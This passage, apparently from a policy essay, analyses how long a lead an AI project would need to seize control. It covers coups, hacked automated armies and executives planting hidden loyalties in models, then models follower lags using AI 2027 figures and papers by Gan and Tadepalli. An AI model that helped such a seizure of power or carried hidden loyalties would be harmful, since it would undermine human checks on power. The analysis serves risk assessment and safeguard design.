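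For questions of control, this suggests separating fixed tasks from contests. An auditor checking a company's accounts or looking for a known kind of backdoor needs AI that is good enough for the job, and a follower's model may be enough. In a contest between hackers and defenders, the side with the better AI may keep winning however good both become. Fogelson and colleagues expect concentration in some areas and wide access in others. Their proofs concern the long run, though, and don't establish when a follower will catch up. A lead that will disappear in ten years could still matter if the leading project could use it to seize power in six months.

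### The time it takes to build things

Better AI doesn't immediately produce better weapons. According to construction times collected by Sytsma, a chip factory takes about 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues think that even AI far better than humans might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments, supply chains for special materials, and regulation could still slow it down.

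The time it takes to build a new kind of army is probably the best reason to doubt that a lead of a month or two would let one country conquer the others. If building one takes two years, a follower two months behind can start its own long before the leader has finished. Large numbers of robots might speed up the work, but someone would have to build them first.

The delay offers less protection against people who don't need to build anything. A president already has an army, a group that can hack autonomous weapons can use ones that others built, and a group that wants to win elections or persuade a few important officials may need no weapons at all. Slow construction is therefore a much better defence against a foreign rival or an ambitious company than against someone who already holds power in government.

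### Stopping the leader early

Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals might attack, or threaten to, before that happens. A leader that expects this might agree to slow down, or it might hide its progress and hurry.

A follower with a good reason to act might still act too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Leaders with so little time could easily overlook a threat, or launch an attack over a false alarm.

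They would also need to know what the leading project was using internally. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in AI research or don't say what companies must report. A foreign intelligence agency might find out anyway, but a legislature that relies on voluntary disclosure might not.

Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to checks on power within a country. In their view, states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Someone with secret or privileged access to the best AI could use it to persuade important decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation, so it would be easier to take over.

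They present this as a serious possibility but don't estimate its probability or how long a lead it would require. They also think the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and that better defences could make the world more stable. Davidson is a co-author, so the paper isn't fully independent support for Forethought's argument. But the other co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so concern about concentrated power extends beyond a few specialists in coups.

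### What needs a long lead and what doesn't

The table sorts the main routes to control by the lead each would probably need. None of the works above gives exact thresholds, so the sorting is a judgement based on how each route works.

| Route to control | Lead over rivals | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One country overpowers the rest | Long compared with both takeoff and the time needed to build or adapt weapons | Rivals who don't attack first |
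| One bloc becomes far richer than another | Possibly only a few months, if the lead compounds | Usually ten years or more |
| A small group hacks an automated army | Large, in hacking skill, over whoever defends the army | Autonomous weapons already in wide use |
| A small group secretly builds an army | Long enough to finish before others can respond | Factories, materials and secrecy |
| An executive plants hidden loyalties | None in principle, though a lead over auditors helps | Control of training, and secrecy |
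| A head of state misuses loyal military AI | None | Authority over the armed forces, and weak rules about illegal orders |
| Insiders use AI to outmanoeuvre political opponents | None over other companies, if those companies also keep their best AI private | Exclusive access, and opponents with much weaker AI |

The first four routes involve beating someone who is resisting, so the gap in capability matters a great deal. A one-month lead would probably be too short for any of them except the economic one, unless the leader's research had sped up enormously and the follower's had not. In the last three routes, people inside an institution misuse authority or access they already have, and they keep that authority even if a rival company is level with the leader.

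The remedies also differ in whether they depend on the size of the lead. Forethought recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders, that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and that companies record how even their most senior executives use the best models. These rules would be useful whether the leader was a week or two years ahead. Forethought also wants armies to develop their AI with the help of several independent projects, so that a hidden loyalty that one company built into its AI can't spread through the whole force. That works only while several projects are close to the leader. A government that merged its companies to beat a foreign rival would lose this protection just as it concentrated power in a single project.

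## Calculating what one, two, six or more months would mean

A project needs a large capability advantage to overpower a rival that resists. We can estimate that advantage from a lead in months only if we also know how fast the leader is progressing. *AI 2027* gives enough numbers for a rough conversion, and two papers from autumn 2026 allow others. The results illustrate what follows from assumed speeds of progress. They cover only capability, and a project can be far more capable than its rivals without controlling them.

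### Turning a lag into missing research

Call a month of algorithmic research by humans without AI help an ordinary month. If a follower is *L* months behind on the same path as the leader, it lacks whatever the leader discovered in the last *L* months. The size of the gap at time *T* is therefore the leader's progress multiplier, *m*, added up over those months:

gap in ordinary months = ∫ *m*(*t*) d*t*, from *T* − *L* to *T*

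OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. DeepCent is two months behind, so in August it lacks between 20 and 50 ordinary months of research. If the multiplier rises by a steady percentage over those two months, the gap is about 33 ordinary months.

Because algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress, 33 months of algorithmic research amount to about 17 months of ordinary progress. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, that would be about 20 points, more than the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

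A constant two-month lag becomes a larger gap in progress as OpenBrain's multiplier rises. It equals 3 ordinary months of progress in early 2026, when the multiplier is 1.5. By March 2027 it equals about 7, rising to about 33 in August and 56 in September, when the multiplier reaches 50.

### Where a follower stands in December 2027

In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher in August, the superintelligent AI researcher in November and superintelligence in December. The table shows where followers on the same path would be in December. It uses the story's multipliers up to September, then Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for November (250) and December (2,000), with steady percentage growth assumed between the given values.

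| Lag | Follower's level in December | Its multiplier | Research it lacks, at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | About 70 years |
| 2 months | Between superhuman and superintelligent AI researcher | About 110 | About 84 years |
| 6 months | Between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher | 10 | About 97 years |
| 9 months | Superhuman coder | 4 | About 98 years |

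A follower one month behind has AI that is vastly better than any human at AI research, but it lacks 70 years of the leader's work. Lengthening the lag from one month to nine adds only 28 years to that gap, because OpenBrain does most of its research in the last few weeks. Lengthening it from nine months to 12 would add less than a year, although the follower would then have a multiplier of only about 2.

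The follower's own level therefore shows the difference between a short lag and a long one better than the number of missing years does. A project one month behind could reach superintelligence in January 2028, while one nine months behind still depends on human researchers to choose its experiments and would get there in September. The longer lag gives the leader eight more months as the only project with superintelligence.

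The totals are close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's separate guesses about how long humans alone would need for each step. Their median guesses are 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, another 19 to the superintelligent researcher, and another 95 to superintelligence. These add up to 118 years, compared with 98 in the table. They also chose the multipliers, so the agreement shows only that their numbers are consistent with each other.

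Their 80% interval for the last step is very wide, running from 2.4 years of human work to a million. With a multiplier of 250, 2.4 years of work would take three and a half days, so the leader would finish the step before a follower a month behind had started it. A million years of work would take five centuries even with a multiplier of 2,000, and a month's lag would hardly matter. The story also dates its milestones only to the month, so a lag of one or two months could be off by several weeks.

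### Stretching and compressing the nine months

Given *AI 2027*'s fivefold uncertainty, getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence could take as little as 1.8 months or as much as 45, instead of nine. The next table scales the time between milestones proportionally and again shows the follower's level when the leader reaches superintelligence.

| Lag | Takeoff of 1.8 months | Takeoff of 45 months |
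|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher | Past superintelligent AI researcher |
| 2 months | Not yet a superhuman coder | Past superintelligent AI researcher |
| 6 months | Not yet a superhuman coder | Just short of superintelligent AI researcher |
| 9 months | Not yet a superhuman coder | Between superhuman and superintelligent AI researcher |

The median lead between American companies in 2025 and early 2026 was 56 days, or about 1.8 months. In the fastest case, takeoff also lasts 1.8 months, so a lead of two months, or even the median lead, would be enough for one project to finish takeoff before the next one started. In the slowest case, takeoff lasts 45 months. A two-month lead would be about 4% of that, and the second company would be close behind throughout.

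China's average lag of seven months would equal most of the takeoff in the story itself, but less than a sixth of the 45-month takeoff in the slow version. Even if the United States had the 24-month lead that Anthropic targets, China would still have had superhuman coders for 21 months when the United States reached superintelligence in the slow version, and would be about four months away from a superhuman AI researcher.

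A slow takeoff is a real possibility. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer. The project's newer model has a slower median takeoff than *AI 2027* did, but still gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s median.

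### A takeoff that speeds up near the end

Stretching the scenario's timeline evenly may overstate followers' chances of keeping up in a slow takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month takeoff in which the second half of the progress takes only about three months. Gan was studying why companies race and took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

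Gan measures capability on an index from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates as AI improves and compute grows. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with AI at the top of the index as with AI at the bottom. Compute doubles every six months, and because quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, this growth alone doubles the pace every year.

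With these assumptions, a project *t* months into takeoff has reached

*F* = −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − 0.492 × (2<sup>*t*/12</sup> − 1))

*F* is 1 at 18 months and 0.49 at 15 months, so a follower three months behind is only about halfway when the leader finishes. The table applies Gan's formula to other lags and to two of the other takeoff lengths Gan tests.

| Lag | Follower's progress, 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
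|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 months | 47% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 months | 34% | 49% | 58% |
| 6 months | 12% | 29% | 40% |
| 9 months | 0% | 18% | 29% |
| 12 months | Not started | 10% | 21% |

Making takeoff four times as long raises the two-month follower's progress only from 47% to 67%, because a longer takeoff in this model mostly adds slow months at the start, and the end is still fast. Comparing a lag with the whole length of takeoff can therefore be misleading. Two months are only 6% of a 36-month takeoff, but the leader covers a third of the index in its last two months.

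The percentages are positions on an index with no natural unit, so a follower at 60% isn't 60% as capable. Gan also compared the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch. Their medians all lie between 9 and 18 months, but each forecast leaves a 10% chance of a much longer takeoff, lasting at least 3.6 years in one of them and at least 15.5 years in another. The 36-month column is therefore slower than the medians but well within the range those forecasters consider possible.

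Gan's model separately assumes how much a lead helps a company win a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level. A two-month lead raises the chance only to about 37%, even though the two rivals would be at 60% of the index when the leader finished. Gan chose the strength of this effect so that three racing companies would each put half their compute into research, so these figures aren't evidence of how much a lead helps. They do show that a large gap in capability need not bring a large advantage in the market.

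### Does research feed on itself?

If each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, a project that stays a fixed number of months behind the leader will fall further behind in capability, even without more compute. This acceleration eventually fades if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), GovAI researcher Tadepalli estimates which is more likely when compute and human staff stay fixed. Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same number of chips has to cover more and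 more tasks.

Tadepalli expresses each part as a return on research. A return of 1 means doubling the total research effort so far yields one doubling of what research needs to continue at the same pace. If the return is above 1, progress accelerates.

| Return | Estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
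| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The efficiency estimate comes mainly from the rate of decline in the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test, divided by the growth in research staff. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to compute.

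Research feeds on itself in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability that it will happen. The inputs are noisy and come from a period when humans still did most of the research. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which could slow the loop further. Efficiency is the weaker part in 80% of the simulations, which is a better-supported result. Measuring the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

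The AI Futures Project's newer model also leaves the question open. In the older takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only the AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the older model. Where they don't get shorter, growing compute and better coding can still speed up takeoff.

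Suppose the follower is two months behind and the leader's first doubling takes two months, so that the follower is one doubling behind when the leader completes it. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the follower has completed fewer than two when the leader completes its fourth, and the leader's multiplier is nearly five times the follower's. If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the follower has completed almost three and a half at that point, and the leader's multiplier is only 1.5 times the follower's. Tadepalli's median of 0.99 is close to the case where every doubling takes the same time and the leader's multiplier stays at twice the follower's.

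### If the follower has more or less compute

So far, every follower has repeated the leader's path exactly, with the compute the leader had *L* months earlier. A follower with more compute than that would narrow the gap. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a company that started three months late but had as much compute as the leader on every date would finish only 1.1 months after the leader. It would be at 71% instead of 49% when the leader finished. A company that started six months late with the same compute would finish 2.4 months behind. Two well-funded American companies might have equal compute.

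A follower with less compute falls behind even if it starts takeoff on the same day as the leader. The next table extends Gan's finding that halving a company's research compute lengthens its takeoff from 18 months to 22.1.

| Leader's compute advantage | Follower finishes later by | Follower's progress when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 months | 44% |
| 5 times | 10.2 months | 22% |
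| 11 times | 15.8 months | 14% |

OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's compute in August 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, five times as much after the merger. The factor of 11 is Anthropic's figure for America's potential advantage over China's AI sector. It gives a lead of about 16 months, which is within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months.

That match only weakly supports the target. Anthropic's figure covers a whole country's compute, which several American companies would share, while a Chinese government could give most of its compute to one project. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace and, above all, on the assumption that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But Chinese companies have so far stayed within several months of the frontier largely by learning from it.

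### Theft and publication

If the follower steals the leader's model, it catches up to where the leader was at the time of the theft, however far behind it was before. The new lag is the time the follower needs to get the model running, and it grows again if the follower has less compute than the leader.

The timing of a theft therefore matters. Suppose a follower with half the leader's compute steals the leader's model and methods halfway through Gan's takeoff, about 15 months in, and can use them immediately. The follower would finish 1.1 months after the leader instead of 4.1. With a fifth of the leader's compute, it would finish three months after the leader instead of ten. A theft near the end could almost eliminate the lag, while DeepCent's theft in February 2027, before takeoff began, left plenty of time for the gap to reopen.

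AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) concludes that the United States could have a larger lead at the stage when a lead matters most if it slows down while rapidly improving security. American companies can't yet keep out a determined state, so China might get superhuman AI soon after they build it.

Publishing research also shortens a lag. If every company in Gan's model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others. If they published after a delay, each would keep a head start about as long as the delay.

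### If the leader pauses

If the follower continues along *AI 2027*'s path at its usual speed, a leader nine months ahead could spend eight months on safety work and still reach superintelligence when the follower had only a superintelligent AI researcher. Measured by the research the follower still lacked, the leader would keep 70 years of its 98-year lead, but the follower would catch up in only one month.

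If the follower copies the leader, a pause shortens the lead by less than the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project puts America's raw lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it would have less to copy. These figures imply that China would move at between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed during a halt. At half speed, a three-month American pause would shorten the lead by a month and a half.

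A competitor that doesn't depend on the leader has less reason to slow down. In one of Gan's cases, three companies are equally advanced and one of them cuts research from 50% of its compute to 10%. The other two cut theirs only to 46%. They finish takeoff after about 18.5 months, almost ten months before the more careful company. The risk of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 68%. It would fall to 52% if all three made the same cut.

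### If the improvements run out

The estimate of 70 to 98 years of missing research depends on there being that many years of discoveries to make. Even if there are, later years of research probably improve AI less than earlier ones, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The AI Futures Project has since admitted that its older model for forecasting when the superhuman coder would arrive didn't properly account for these diminishing returns. Correcting that mistake and lowering its estimates of how much early AI speeds up research made the forecast about two years later.

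Algorithmic progress may also have a hard limit. Suppose that in March 2027 OpenBrain has only five to ten ordinary years of algorithmic improvements left, the range in *AI 2027*'s example of falling training costs. At the story's multipliers, it would use them up in about five to six and a half months. Followers one or two months behind would reach the same limit before December and catch up. A follower six months behind would catch up in early 2028, and one nine months behind in mid-2028. OpenBrain might not reach superintelligence without more compute or a new kind of AI. If its rivals had the same algorithms, its remaining advantage would come from having more chips, which would let it train larger models and run more copies of them.
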